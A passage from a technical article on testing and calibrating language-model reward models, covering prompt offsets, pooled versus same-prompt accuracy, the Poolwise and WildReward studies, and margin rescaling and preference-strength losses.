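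For a good and a bad response to the same prompt, the offset cancels. The score difference has mean d and variance s² + s² = 2s², so

same-prompt accuracy = Φ(d / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For responses to different prompts, the difference also contains two independent offsets, which add 2t² to its variance. With many prompts, nearly all pooled pairs are of this kind, so

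pooled AUC = Φ(d / √(2(s² + t²))).

With d = 2 and s = 0.5, same-prompt accuracy is 0.998 however large the offsets are.

| Offset spread t | Same-prompt accuracy | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.64 |

Even when responses to the same prompt are ranked almost perfectly, offsets half as large as the gap between good and bad responses lower the pooled AUC to 0.90. A tester can also estimate the size of the offsets relative to this gap from the same-prompt accuracy and the pooled AUC. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the accuracy and the AUC, respectively, then t/d = √((1/z₂² − 1/z₁²) / 2). A same-prompt accuracy of 0.80 and a pooled AUC of 0.70 would imply offsets about as large as the gap. The estimate is valid only if the offsets are unrelated to quality.

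### How a scorer can ignore the response and still do well

If some prompts have more good responses than others, a scorer that uses only the prompt can have a high pooled AUC. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to every response to the easy prompts in the earlier example and 0.1 to every response to the hard ones. Easy prompts account for 90% of good responses, and hard prompts for 90% of bad ones. A random good response therefore outscores a random bad one in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. Another 18% of pairs are ties, because both responses belong to the same kind of prompt, and each tie counts as half a win. The pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the scorer ranks responses within a prompt no better than chance. The scorer also meets the definitions of equal probability and meaningful averages exactly.

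*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict, before a language model writes an answer, whether it will solve the problem. The predictor's only inputs are the prompt and a record of the language model's earlier successes and failures. For three language models being trained with reinforcement learning, it separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89 in the first pass through the training prompts.

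Training on absolute labels can encourage the shortcut of scoring from the prompt alone, because doing so lowers the loss. In the example, a scorer that gives every response a 50% chance of being good has an average log loss of 0.69, while one that predicts 0.9 or 0.1 from the prompt alone has a loss of 0.33. Zhang and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their setting, where the shortcut is to judge the language model's overall strength and ignore the problem. They also prove that a ranking loss on pairs with the same language model is unaffected by any bias the two items in a pair share, because that bias cancels, just as prompt offsets cancel in pairwise training.

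Drawing one good and one bad response from each prompt removes a prompt-only scorer's advantage. For any two prompts, the scorer correctly ranks the higher-scoring prompt's good response above the other prompt's bad one, but it also wrongly ranks the higher-scoring prompt's bad response above the other prompt's good one. Its AUC on this balanced pool is exactly 0.50. The table compares the prompt-only scorer with the two scorers from the earlier example.

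| Scorer | Same-prompt accuracy | Pooled AUC | Balanced pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Prompt only | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Check and difficulty combined | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The combined scorer has the highest pooled AUC, but its AUC falls to 0.65 on the balanced pool, where the difficulty information in its scores acts as an offset.

### Measuring both kinds of ranking on the same responses

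A test needs several labelled responses per prompt, and four is a workable number. With only one response per prompt, a tester cannot separate the prompt's effect on the score from the response's. As in a margin test, the responses should resemble those the reward model will score in use. Raters should grade each one without seeing the others. The pooled test should include prompts whose responses are all good or all bad, although they can't contribute to same-prompt accuracy.

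The tester then computes all three measures from the last table, counting tied scores as half right.

| Same-prompt accuracy | Pooled AUC | Balanced pooled AUC | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Scores rank responses well, and offsets are small |
| High | Low | Low | Offsets unrelated to quality hide real differences |
| High | High | Lower | Score levels follow the share of good responses |
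| Near 0.5 | High | Near 0.5 | Scores mostly reflect the prompt |

Harmful offsets can exist even when same-prompt accuracy and ordinary pooled AUC are similar, because useful information about difficulty can compensate for them. The balanced pool would distinguish this case from one without offsets.

A language model used as a judge came close to the pattern in the last row. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over all responses, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Ties contributed to this, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both responses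 in 67% of same-prompt pairs. It was right on 67.6% of the untied pairs, but on only 55.2% of all pairs when ties counted as half right.

### Splitting the variance

A variance split shows how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. With n responses per prompt, let V_M be the variance of the prompts' average scores and V_W the average variance within a prompt. Then

between-prompt variance = V_M − V_W / n

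between-prompt share = between-prompt variance / (between-prompt variance + V_W).

The subtraction matters because averages of a few responses differ by chance. With four responses per prompt and no real differences between prompts, the variance of the prompt averages would still be 25% of the total variance.

The between-prompt share of score variance means little without the same share for the labels. In the model with d = 2, s = 0.5 and t = 2, suppose half the responses to every prompt are good. The score variance is 4 between prompts and 1.25 within them, so the between-prompt share is 76%. The same share for the labels is zero, because every prompt has the same proportion of good responses. The between-prompt variation in scores therefore comes entirely from the offsets.

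Noisy labels complicate this comparison because random disagreement between raters adds variance within prompts, which lowers the share of label variance that lies between prompts. Dividing that share by the reliability of the ratings gives a rough correction. For HelpSteer's validation data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculate that the correction raises the share from 0.26 to 0.42 if the reliability is 0.62, or to 0.32 if it is 0.83. They took both reliability values from other sources because HelpSteer has only one rater per response.

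Even equal shares don't establish comparability, since the reward model may give its highest scores to the wrong prompts. The tester should therefore also correlate each prompt's average score with its average label, using different responses for the two averages. If both averages use the same responses, a model can appear to have information about prompt levels when it has none. For example, if prompts don't really differ and scores correlate with labels at 0.5 for individual responses, the prompt averages will also correlate at about 0.5.

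Landesberg's figures show how much prompt levels can contribute to an overall correlation, which is the sum of two parts:

r = √(B₁B₂) · r_between + √(W₁W₂) · r_within.

The between-prompt shares, B₁ and B₂, were 74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the labels, so the within-prompt shares, W₁ and W₂, were 26% and 19%. The within-prompt part of the 0.47 is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, and the other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts. How meaningful this agreement is depends on the reference labels, which Landesberg used as released.

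The variance split cannot show which of two models selects better responses. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out, a strictly increasing transformation of all scores can change the between-prompt share of the variance without changing which responses a filter keeps.

### Control tests for what drives the levels

A prompt-only baseline shows how much of a pooled AUC can be achieved without reading the response. The tester trains a small model on half the prompts to predict the label from the prompt alone, then measures its pooled AUC on the other half. If the baseline reaches 0.88 and the reward model reaches 0.90, the reward model's AUC is weak evidence that its scores reflect response quality. The tester can also fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the baseline's prediction and the reward model's score, to see whether the score improves on the baseline.

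Scoring one fixed reply under every prompt isolates the prompt's effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a polite sentence that promises help but gives none. This reply is about equally useless for every prompt, so under equal error rates its score should barely change. If its standard deviation across prompts is as large as the usual gap between good and bad responses, the prompt offsets are serious. If its scores also correlate with the average scores of real responses, the same feature of the prompt probably affects both. Using several fixed replies guards against one that happens to suit certain prompts, such as a refusal, which is the right answer to some harmful requests.

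The reverse test keeps each response and replaces its prompt with a generic instruction such as "Please respond." If the scores still cluster by original prompt, the clustering must come from something that responses to the same prompt share, such as their topic, style or length. These unusual inputs may change the reward model's behaviour, so the test is better at suggesting a cause than at measuring how large its effect is.

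Pairing responses with wrong prompts shows whether the score depends on the fit between prompt and response. With four wrong prompts per response, the correct prompt would score highest 20% of the time by chance. But a wrong prompt with a large positive offset can beat the correct one for any response. Swapping two prompts A and B, with responses a and b, removes this problem:

fit = [r(A, a) − r(B, a)] + [r(B, b) − r(A, b)].

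Each prompt and each response appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so prompt offsets cancel, and so does any general preference for one response. An average near zero means the reward model's scores don't reflect how well a response fits its prompt. A positive average shows that they do, but it doesn't measure the size of the offsets. The test is harder when the wrong prompts come from a related task. If the average is positive for random prompts but near zero for related ones, the reward model may only be matching topics.

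The tester should also control for response length, because some prompts call for longer responses than others. One way is to recompute pooled AUC using only pairs of good and bad responses whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If the AUC drops, the score levels partly reflected length. That may be legitimate if longer responses were better, so the tester should check whether the labels also rise with length. The tester should check prompt length in the same way. If the reward model gives lower scores to responses to long prompts and raters do not, its scores have an offset that depends on prompt length.

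### Checking one threshold on each kind of prompt

The most direct test for a filter is to choose a threshold on half the prompts and apply it to the other half, separately for each important kind of prompt, such as coding, poetry and safety. The pattern of errors helps identify the fault. In the table, good responses score 2 on average and bad ones 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.

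| Kind of prompt | Good responses rejected | Bad responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 16% | 16% |
| Scores 1 point too high | 2% | 50% |
| Noise twice as large | 31% | 31% |

An offset in the scores for one kind of prompt lowers one error rate and raises the other, while poor ranking raises both. Moving the threshold for that kind of prompt can correct a pure offset, but it can't reduce both errors when the ranking is poor.

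To test equal probability, the tester groups responses with similar scores and compares the share of acceptable ones across kinds of prompt. If 90% of the coding responses with scores near 3 are acceptable but only 60% of the poems are, the same score corresponds to different probabilities for code and poems. For a filter that keeps a top fraction of responses, the tester compares the average label of the kept responses with the averages for a random selection and a selection by the prompt-only baseline.

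Confidence intervals should again come from resampling whole prompts, as Landesberg does with 1,000 resamples. This matters even more for pooled measures than for margins, because all responses to a prompt share that prompt's offset. If 76% of the score variance lies between prompts, 1,000 responses from 100 prompts estimate the average score about as precisely as 130 independent responses. The tester should reselect the top fraction in every resample, since the responses in it depend on which prompts are drawn. With a limited budget for labels, adding prompts usually improves these estimates more than adding responses to the same prompts.

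## What tests across prompts have found in pairwise reward models

Two studies from 2026 tested whether reward model scores are comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared scores with human ratings of several responses per prompt, so they could separate differences between prompts from differences between responses to the same prompt. Peng and colleagues had only one response per prompt, with a label inferred from the user's reaction, and attributed poor comparability to pairwise training.

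### Models and ratings in the Poolwise study

The main analysis in *Poolwise* covers six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three are pairwise: Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (Skywork-V2), Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (Skywork-Llama) and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM (Tulu-3). The other three, ArmoRM, URM and DPA, were trained to predict absolute ratings, and *Poolwise* uses their helpfulness predictions as scores. They are a useful comparison because their training penalises prompt offsets.

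The human ratings run from 0 to 4 and come from two datasets. The researchers used 378 prompts from HelpSteer with four responses each, where one rater judged each response independently. They also used 519 prompts from HelpSteer2 with two responses each, where each rating is the average of three raters' scores. ArmoRM and DPA were trained on data that included HelpSteer, which may inflate their results on that dataset.

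### How much of the score variance lies between prompts

The table gives the between-prompt share of the variance, with 95% intervals.

| Source | Learned from | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 0.26 (0.20 to 0.33) | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.10) |
| Skywork-V2 | Pairs | 0.56 (0.49 to 0.61) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| Skywork-Llama | Pairs | 0.65 (0.59 to 0.70) | 0.45 (0.36 to 0.53) |
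| Tulu-3 | Pairs | 0.61 (0.56 to 0.66) | 0.64 (0.57 to 0.71) |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 0.49 (0.41 to 0.56) | 0.51 (0.41 to 0.60) |
| URM | Ratings | 0.58 (0.51 to 0.63) | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.43) |
| DPA | Ratings | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.53) | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.68) |

All six models have a much larger between-prompt share than the human ratings do. Pairwise training can't be the only reason, since the models trained on ratings show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a general-purpose language model that the researchers asked to rate the responses, shows it too. Its share on HelpSteer was 0.60 (0.54 to 0.66).

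Part of the gap comes from disagreement between raters, which lowers the human share. Reward model scores contain little comparable noise. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded the HelpSteer2 prompts, the rewording accounted for only 1% to 5% of the score variance. Correcting the HelpSteer ratings for disagreement raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes the ratings are. The top of that range is close to Skywork-V2's share of 0.56, so rater disagreement could explain nearly all of that model's gap, but less of the gap for Skywork-Llama and Tulu-3.

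A model with a larger share doesn't necessarily exaggerate the differences between prompts in absolute terms. When the researchers converted scores to rating units with the best-fitting straight line, the between-prompt variance on HelpSteer was 0.09 to 0.12 for the pairwise models and 0.22 (0.15 to 0.28) for the ratings. The conversion shrinks scores that predict ratings poorly, so these low values reflect weak prediction as well as small differences.

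### What the score levels depend on

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the levels come from the responses alone by replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction and scoring the responses again. The table gives the new between-prompt shares and the correlation between each prompt's average score before and after the replacement.

| Model | HelpSteer share | HelpSteer correlation | HelpSteer2 share | HelpSteer2 correlation |
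|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.52 (0.43 to 0.60) | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Llama | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.44 (0.33 to 0.54) | 0.13 |
| Tulu-3 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.55 (0.48 to 0.61) | 0.81 |
| ArmoRM | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.59 (0.52 to 0.65) | 0.58 |
| URM | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.59 (0.44 to 0.72) | 0.14 |
| DPA | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.48 (0.39 to 0.57) | 0.73 |

The shares stayed high, and some rose, but the correlations show that prompts often did not keep their original levels. For the two Skywork models on HelpSteer, most of the prompts whose responses scored highest under the generic instruction had not scored highest before. Tulu-3 is the exception among the pairwise models because its levels depend more on features of the responses themselves.

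Score levels also tracked quality more closely with the real prompts. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58, compared with −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic prompt. The useful part of a reward model's score levels therefore depends on the prompt.

Response length explains little of why the pairwise Skywork models give higher scores on some prompts than on others. On HelpSteer2, length accounted for 13% (3% to 22%) of the between-prompt variance in Skywork-V2's scores and 4% (−1% to 10%) in Skywork-Llama's, compared with about a third in ArmoRM's and DPA's. On HelpSteer, it accounted for at most 4% in any of the six models. Adjusting for length changed the share of score variance that lies between prompts by no more than 0.05 on either dataset.

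Prompt length is a more likely source of error. For single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2, Skywork-V2 scored responses to the longer half 0.25 standard deviations lower than responses to the shorter half (interval 0.10 to 0.41), and Tulu-3 scored them 0.22 lower (0.07 to 0.37). The human ratings differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. But HelpSteer2's ratings barely differ between prompts of any kind, so they may not reflect a drop in quality on long prompts even if there is one.

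Scoring one fixed reply under every prompt shows prompt offsets more directly. The fixed reply's score correlated with the average score of the real responses at 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) for Skywork-V2, 0.34 for Skywork-Llama and 0.40 (0.32 to 0.48) for Tulu-3. For the models trained on ratings, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.18. These results fit the theory that pairwise training leaves larger offsets, but three models of each kind are too few to establish it.

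These correlations also suggest that a simple offset explains only part of the variation in average scores across prompts. A correlation of 0.40 means the fixed reply's score accounts for about 16% of that variation. With an empty reply instead, the pairwise models' correlations were 0.36 to 0.55, so the share could be as high as 30%. Both estimates are rough because the same reply may suit some prompts better than others.

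The models' scores depend heavily on how well a response fits its prompt. Pairing each real response with four random wrong prompts lowered its score by an average of 3.16 standard deviations (3.08 to 3.23) for Skywork-V2, 3.60 (3.52 to 3.68) for Skywork-Llama and 1.09 (1.04 to 1.14) for Tulu-3. The correct prompt gave the highest score for 99%, 98% and 88% of responses, compared with 20% by chance. In a harder version with three related tasks, the correct prompt gave the highest score for 96% to 97% of responses. So the pairwise models do more than match topics, though this test doesn't measure their offsets.

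### What centring did to selection

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred scores by subtracting an estimate of each prompt's level, which was the average score of separately generated responses, usually 12 per prompt. They kept the top 30% of all responses by raw or centred score.

They ran this test on HelpSteer and two other datasets. RoSE has 500 news articles with eight summaries each, and a summary's quality is the share of the article's key facts that it covers. IFEval has 541 prompts with six responses each, and a program checks whether each response follows the instructions. The table shows how centring changed the average quality of the kept responses.

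| Model | HelpSteer, 0 to 4 | RoSE, 0 to 1 | IFEval, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 | −0.333 (−0.430 to −0.229) | −0.025 (−0.040 to −0.009) | −0.096 (−0.132 to −0.059) |
| Skywork-Llama | −0.264 (−0.379 to −0.174) | −0.052 (−0.073 to −0.033) | −0.087 (−0.124 to −0.048) |
| Tulu-3 | −0.148 (−0.253 to −0.079) | −0.007 (−0.020 to 0.005) | −0.095 (−0.143 to −0.048) |
| ArmoRM | −0.128 (−0.216 to −0.068) | 0.003 (−0.007 to 0.015) | −0.059 (−0.107 to −0.013) |
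| URM | −0.150 (−0.225 to −0.073) | −0.024 (−0.036 to −0.011) | −0.101 (−0.142 to −0.058) |
| DPA | −0.066 (−0.134 to −0.018) | −0.009 (−0.014 to −0.001) | −0.107 (−0.160 to −0.058) |

Centring made selection worse in 17 of the 18 cases, although the interval for Tulu-3 on RoSE includes zero. On HelpSteer, where the losses were large, Skywork-V2's raw scores selected responses with an average rating of 3.27, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Centring replaced half of those responses. The ones it removed had an average rating of 3.31 and the ones it added averaged 2.65, so the overall average fell by 0.50 × (3.31 − 2.65) = 0.33, about three quarters of the model's advantage over random selection.

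For both Skywork models, prompt-level information was more useful for selecting responses than score differences within a prompt. On held-out HelpSteer prompts, a predictor using only prompt-level information selected responses with an average rating of 3.05 for Skywork-V2 and 3.15 for Skywork-Llama, compared with 2.94 and 2.95 using only centred scores. For Tulu-3, the two were about equal, at 3.02 and 3.05.

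These results show that the levels contain useful information, but not that they are free of error. The average score of the generated responses reflects both the prompt offset and the real difficulty of the prompt, because the small language models that wrote them do worse on hard prompts. Subtracting this average removes both. On IFEval, all six responses passed the check for 218 prompts and all six failed for 54, so choosing between responses could not help for half the prompts. A filter could improve its selection on those prompts only by favouring the easier ones, and centring removes the information that would let it do so.

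Subtracting only part of the prompt's level didn't help either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried fractions from 0 to 1 on half of the HelpSteer prompts, and for five of the six models the best fraction was zero on both halves. They also fitted separate weights for the prompt's level and for the differences within a prompt. On held-out prompts, this changed the average rating of the selected responses by between −0.011 and 0.018, and every interval included zero.

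### WildReward's test of pooled AUC

Peng and colleagues reached a less favourable view of pairwise models. They drew 5,000 exchanges from a held-out part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, used the user's next message to label each response as accepted or rejected. The researchers then removed some rejected responses to balance the labels. Two of them checked about 1,000 examples by hand for negative feedback that reflected personal taste rather than a poor response. They removed any example that either of them flagged, which left 948 responses.

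WildReward, Peng and colleagues' ordinal reward model, had a higher pooled AUC on these responses than several conventional reward models. They call the difference significant but give the AUC values only in a plot of the ROC curves, without intervals in the text. With 948 responses split about evenly between the two labels, an AUC near 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.03, so small differences between models may be noise.

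They attribute WildReward's advantage to its training on absolute grades, and the other models' weaker results to pairwise training. The test can't support that conclusion, because WildReward was also trained on 186,000 WildChat examples labelled through the same pipeline as the test data, while the conventional models had not learned to predict these labels. WildReward might have won because it had learned to predict what makes WildChat users complain, even if all the models' scores were equally comparable across prompts.

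Some details of the pipeline add to this advantage. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions let gpt-oss-120b label the response based on its own judgement of the response's quality. The pipeline also relabelled some neutral reactions as positive if the user had reacted positively to a nearby response on a similar topic. If the test labels went through the same steps, some of them reflect the labelling model's opinion or the user's reaction to a different response, and WildReward could have learned both patterns in training.

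With only one response per prompt, the test also can't distinguish prompt offsets from poor ranking. Under the normal model in the previous section, a pairwise model with a pooled AUC of 0.65 might have no offsets and rank responses to the same prompt correctly 65% of the time. It could instead rank them correctly 95% of the time and have offsets 1.8 times as large as the average gap between good and bad responses. Centring would greatly improve the model in the second case but wouldn't help in the first.

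A model can also raise its AUC just by recognising difficult requests, if users reject more responses to them. This is possible because the researchers balanced the labels over the whole set, not within each prompt.

The HelpSteer selection test is a useful second comparison because its labels come from independent raters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the responses selected by WildReward's 8-billion-parameter version had an average rating of 3.24, compared with 3.27, 3.24 and 3.20 for the three pairwise models. Centring lowered WildReward's average by 0.165 points, which is within the range of the other models' losses. WildReward's score levels might still be better than theirs if its ranking within prompts is worse, since selection depends on both. But any advantage from ordinal training was too small to make WildReward select better responses than the pairwise models on this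 data.

### Whether pairwise training causes the problem

Released reward models differ in their data, size and training settings as well as their loss function. To isolate the effect of the loss, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned small Qwen3 language models on the same 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2. One version learned to predict the rating of each response. A second learned to predict only the difference between the two ratings in a pair, so its loss did not depend on the overall level of the scores for a prompt. A third was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on preference labels.

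The table shows results on HelpSteer for the 1.7-billion-parameter models. Each figure is an average over five training runs with different random seeds, and the ranges show the lowest and highest run.

| Version | Average rating of kept responses | Same-prompt accuracy | Between-prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratings | 3.22 (3.20 to 3.26) | 68.1% | 0.45 |
| Rating differences only | 3.16 (3.15 to 3.18) | 65.0% | 0.60 |
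| Bradley-Terry | 3.04 (2.97 to 3.11) | 66.8% | 0.71 |

The full-ratings version selected responses rated 0.180 points higher (0.124 to 0.244) than those the Bradley-Terry version selected. Worse ranking within prompts can't explain much of this gap, because same-prompt accuracy differed by only 1.3 percentage points (−0.8 to 3.3). The Bradley-Terry version must have selected worse responses mainly because of its score levels.

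Leaving the level out of the loss explains only some of the gap. The version trained on rating differences was also trained without information about levels, but it trailed the full-ratings version by just 0.060 points (0.028 to 0.103). The other 0.12 points must come from some other feature of the Bradley-Terry version, such as its preference labels, the shape of its loss or its training settings.

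The training settings affect the levels. When the researchers trained the Bradley-Terry version with the settings of the full-ratings version, its between-prompt share on HelpSteer fell from 0.71 to 0.60. When they changed only the random seed, the share ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 over the five Bradley-Terry runs, compared with 0.43 to 0.48 for full ratings. One would expect this instability from a loss that leaves the levels undetermined.

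As a control, the researchers trained another version after shuffling the pair averages of the ratings between prompts, to test whether any target for the level would have helped. The shuffling kept the differences within each pair correct but made the levels wrong. The version trained with correct averages selected responses rated 0.078 points higher (0.039 to 0.136), so the benefit came from information about quality in the averages, not just from having a common scale.

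The result also held in a second experiment, which used different training data: groups of four HelpSteer responses. Including the correct averages raised the rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points (0.072 to 0.160). The model without the averages had slightly higher same-prompt accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), so a developer who chose between the two by that measure would have picked the worse one for filtering.

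These experiments support part of Peng and colleagues' explanation. A loss that ignores score levels makes scores less useful across prompts when the base model and the data stay the same. But the experiments used models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and a few thousand prompts. The released pairwise models learned from much more data, and on HelpSteer the best of them came within 0.06 points of the best rating-trained model.

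### How much of the difference between prompts is error

HelpSteer allows a rough estimate because its human ratings differ between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each prompt's responses into two halves and correlated the average reward model score of one half with the average human rating of the other. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.31. They are low partly because an average over two responses is a noisy measure of a prompt's level. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38 (0.30 to 0.46).

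The usual correction for this noise divides the correlation by the square roots of the two reliabilities. The reliability of the human averages is 0.38. For a model with between-prompt share S, the reliability of an average over two scores is 2S / (1 + S), or 0.62 to 0.79 for shares of 0.45 to 0.65. The corrected correlation is therefore between

0.22 / √(0.38 × 0.79) = 0.40 and 0.31 / √(0.38 × 0.62) = 0.64.

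Squaring these values suggests that rated helpfulness explains 16% to 41% of the variance in score level between prompts. This estimate is rough because it assumes a linear relationship and uses the extremes of each range. The remaining 59% to 84% is error with respect to the helpfulness label, though some of it may reflect qualities that the label leaves out. But all five of HelpSteer's ratings together, including correctness and complexity, explained only 20% to 46% of the between-prompt variance.

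For a pairwise model with a between-prompt share of 0.6, the error in a prompt's level has a standard deviation of about 0.6 to 0.7, measured in standard deviations of all scores. The typical spread of scores within a prompt is √0.4, or about 0.63, so the level error is about as large as the differences between responses to the same prompt.

The levels look worse when tested against other labels. On HelpSteer2, the split comparison gave correlations within 0.08 of zero, so if those ratings are right, nearly all the differences in level are error. But HelpSteer2 is a doubtful standard here, because its ratings of the two responses to a prompt correlated at −0.10, which could happen if raters judged them partly against each other. On a set of Reddit posts and replies, the scores' correlations with votes were 0.00 to 0.09, while the votes on two halves of the replies correlated at 0.54. But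 votes also depend on how many people see a post, and a reward model doesn't have that information.

Errors of this size can affect comparisons between language models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave each of five language models a subset of the prompts, chosen by length or topic, and ranked the models by average score. Over 20 random assignments, the ranking differed from the all-prompt ranking 0 times with Skywork-Llama, 7 times with Skywork-V2 and 8 times with Tulu-3. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since a language model can really be better at short prompts, but a developer can't tell which from the average scores alone.

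Conventional scores are thus partly comparable across prompts. Keeping the top 30% of a large, mixed pool works much better than random selection because the useful signal in the score levels adds up over many responses. This doesn't help when comparing single responses to two different prompts, or when applying a threshold to one kind of prompt whose scores are all too high or too low.

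## How to correct score margins and score levels

Most corrections repair either score margins or prompt offsets, but not both. Rescaling all the scores doesn't make them comparable across prompts, and removing a prompt's offset doesn't change its margins.

Neither operation changes the order of responses to the same prompt. If a reward model has poor same-prompt accuracy, rescaling its scores won't help, and the developer needs better training data or a better model.

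### Rescaling margins on held-out pairs

The simplest way to correct margins is to divide them by the temperature fitted in the margin test. This works when all the margins are too large, or too small, by the same factor. Suppose instead that a model is right on 60% of the pairs where its margin implies 60% confidence, but on only 75% of the pairs where its margin implies 95%. Dividing by 2.7 corrects the large margins but lowers the 60% confidence, which was already correct, to 54%.

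Isotonic regression can correct both. It fits a curve of any shape, provided that accuracy never falls as the margin rises. The tester sorts the pairs by absolute margin and merges neighbouring groups wherever the group with larger margins has lower accuracy. If four groups of 100 pairs have accuracies of 55%, 68%, 64% and 85%, the middle two merge into one group with 66% accuracy. The stated confidences for the original four groups become 55%, 66%, 66% and 85%.

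The curve gives all 200 pairs in the merged group the same confidence, so a developer can no longer send the more doubtful half of them to a judge. It also needs more labels than a temperature, because a temperature is only one number. With a few hundred labelled pairs, a single temperature is safer.

Some distortions depend on how high the scores are as well as on the margin between them, as in the earlier example where someone took the exponential of every score. No curve applied to margins can undo such a distortion. The developer can instead fit an increasing function g to the scores by minimising −log σ(g(r₁) − g(r₂)) over held-out pairs, where r₁ is the preferred response's score and r₂ is the other response's score. In the example, g would be the logarithm. This method works only if prompt offsets are small, because an offset moves a prompt's scores to a different part of g.

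None of these methods can repair margins that usually favour the wrong response, as Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's do on the Hard pairs in RM-Bench.

A fitted temperature also goes out of date as training changes the policy's responses. A developer who relies on calibrated margins during training should label new pairs from the current policy and refit. In the earlier example, 1,000 pairs gave an interval of about 0.3 either side of a temperature of 1.7. With 300 pairs it would be about 0.5 either side, enough to detect a doubling of the temperature but not a 20% rise.

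Refitting matters most for cutoffs and for combining margins with other evidence, such as a judge's verdict.

### Training with preference strength

An ordinary preference label gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. Some datasets record both. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses and say whether the better one was slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). They then compared three losses, where Δ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's and m is the strength:

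Regular: −log σ(Δ)

Margin-adjusted: −log σ(Δ − m)

Scaled: −m · log σ(Δ)

Meta's Llama 2 team introduced the margin-adjusted loss, which treats the preferred response as if it had scored m points lower. For a "much better" pair (m = 3) whose scores differ by 3, the regular loss is 0.05 and the margin-adjusted loss is 0.69, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating each pair m times in the training data.

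Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models with each loss on 6,766 pairs. The table shows their overall accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Loss | Starting from a chat model | Starting from a model trained on helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin-adjusted | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best in both columns, and a variant of the 93.7% model led the RewardBench ranking in October 2024 with 94.1%. The scaled loss beat the regular loss by about 1 point on a benchmark of 2,985 tasks, where sampling error alone is at least half a point for each figure. When Wang and colleagues used the same three losses in DPO, the resulting language models scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with intervals of about 3 points either way.

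These figures measure ranking, and a loss that improves ranking can make calibration worse. Suppose 88% of raters prefer the first of two responses, so a calibrated margin is 2, and all raters report the same strength of preference. The margin-adjusted loss is lowest at a margin of 2.9 if that strength is 1, which implies 95%, and at 4.9 if it is 3, which implies 99%, so it makes the model overconfident by design. The scaled loss is lowest at 2 in both cases, because the weight m is the same for both groups of raters. But if the 88% call their choice much better and the 12% call theirs slightly better, the weighted odds are (0.88 × 3) / (0.12 × 1) = 22 to 1, and the scaled loss is lowest at 3.1, which implies 96%. A developer who wants probabilities should fit a temperature after training with either loss.

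Wang and colleagues' label cleaning also removes information about disagreement. For each pair, they kept the three most similar votes, then dropped the pair if even those votes were far apart or averaged about zero. This raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. Conflicting labels keep a model's score margins small, so a model trained on the cleaned data may produce larger margins than the agreement among new raters would justify.

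Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response takes extra effort. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers preference strength from signals that developers may already have, such as how quickly a rater answered. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, but some raters are generally faster than others. The method therefore compares response times only within a group, such as the answers of one rater, and uses only their order.

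The next step is to train the reward model to reproduce that order. In each group, the method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial item with a fixed margin of 0 at the bottom. The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of the whole ranking. At each step, the probability that a comparison comes next is the exponential of its margin divided by the sum of the exponentials of the margins of all items not yet ranked.

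Take a group with one fast comparison and one slow one. If the reward model gives the fast one a margin of 1.7 and the slow one 0.5, the probability of the correct ranking is

[e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1)] × [e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1)] = 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42,

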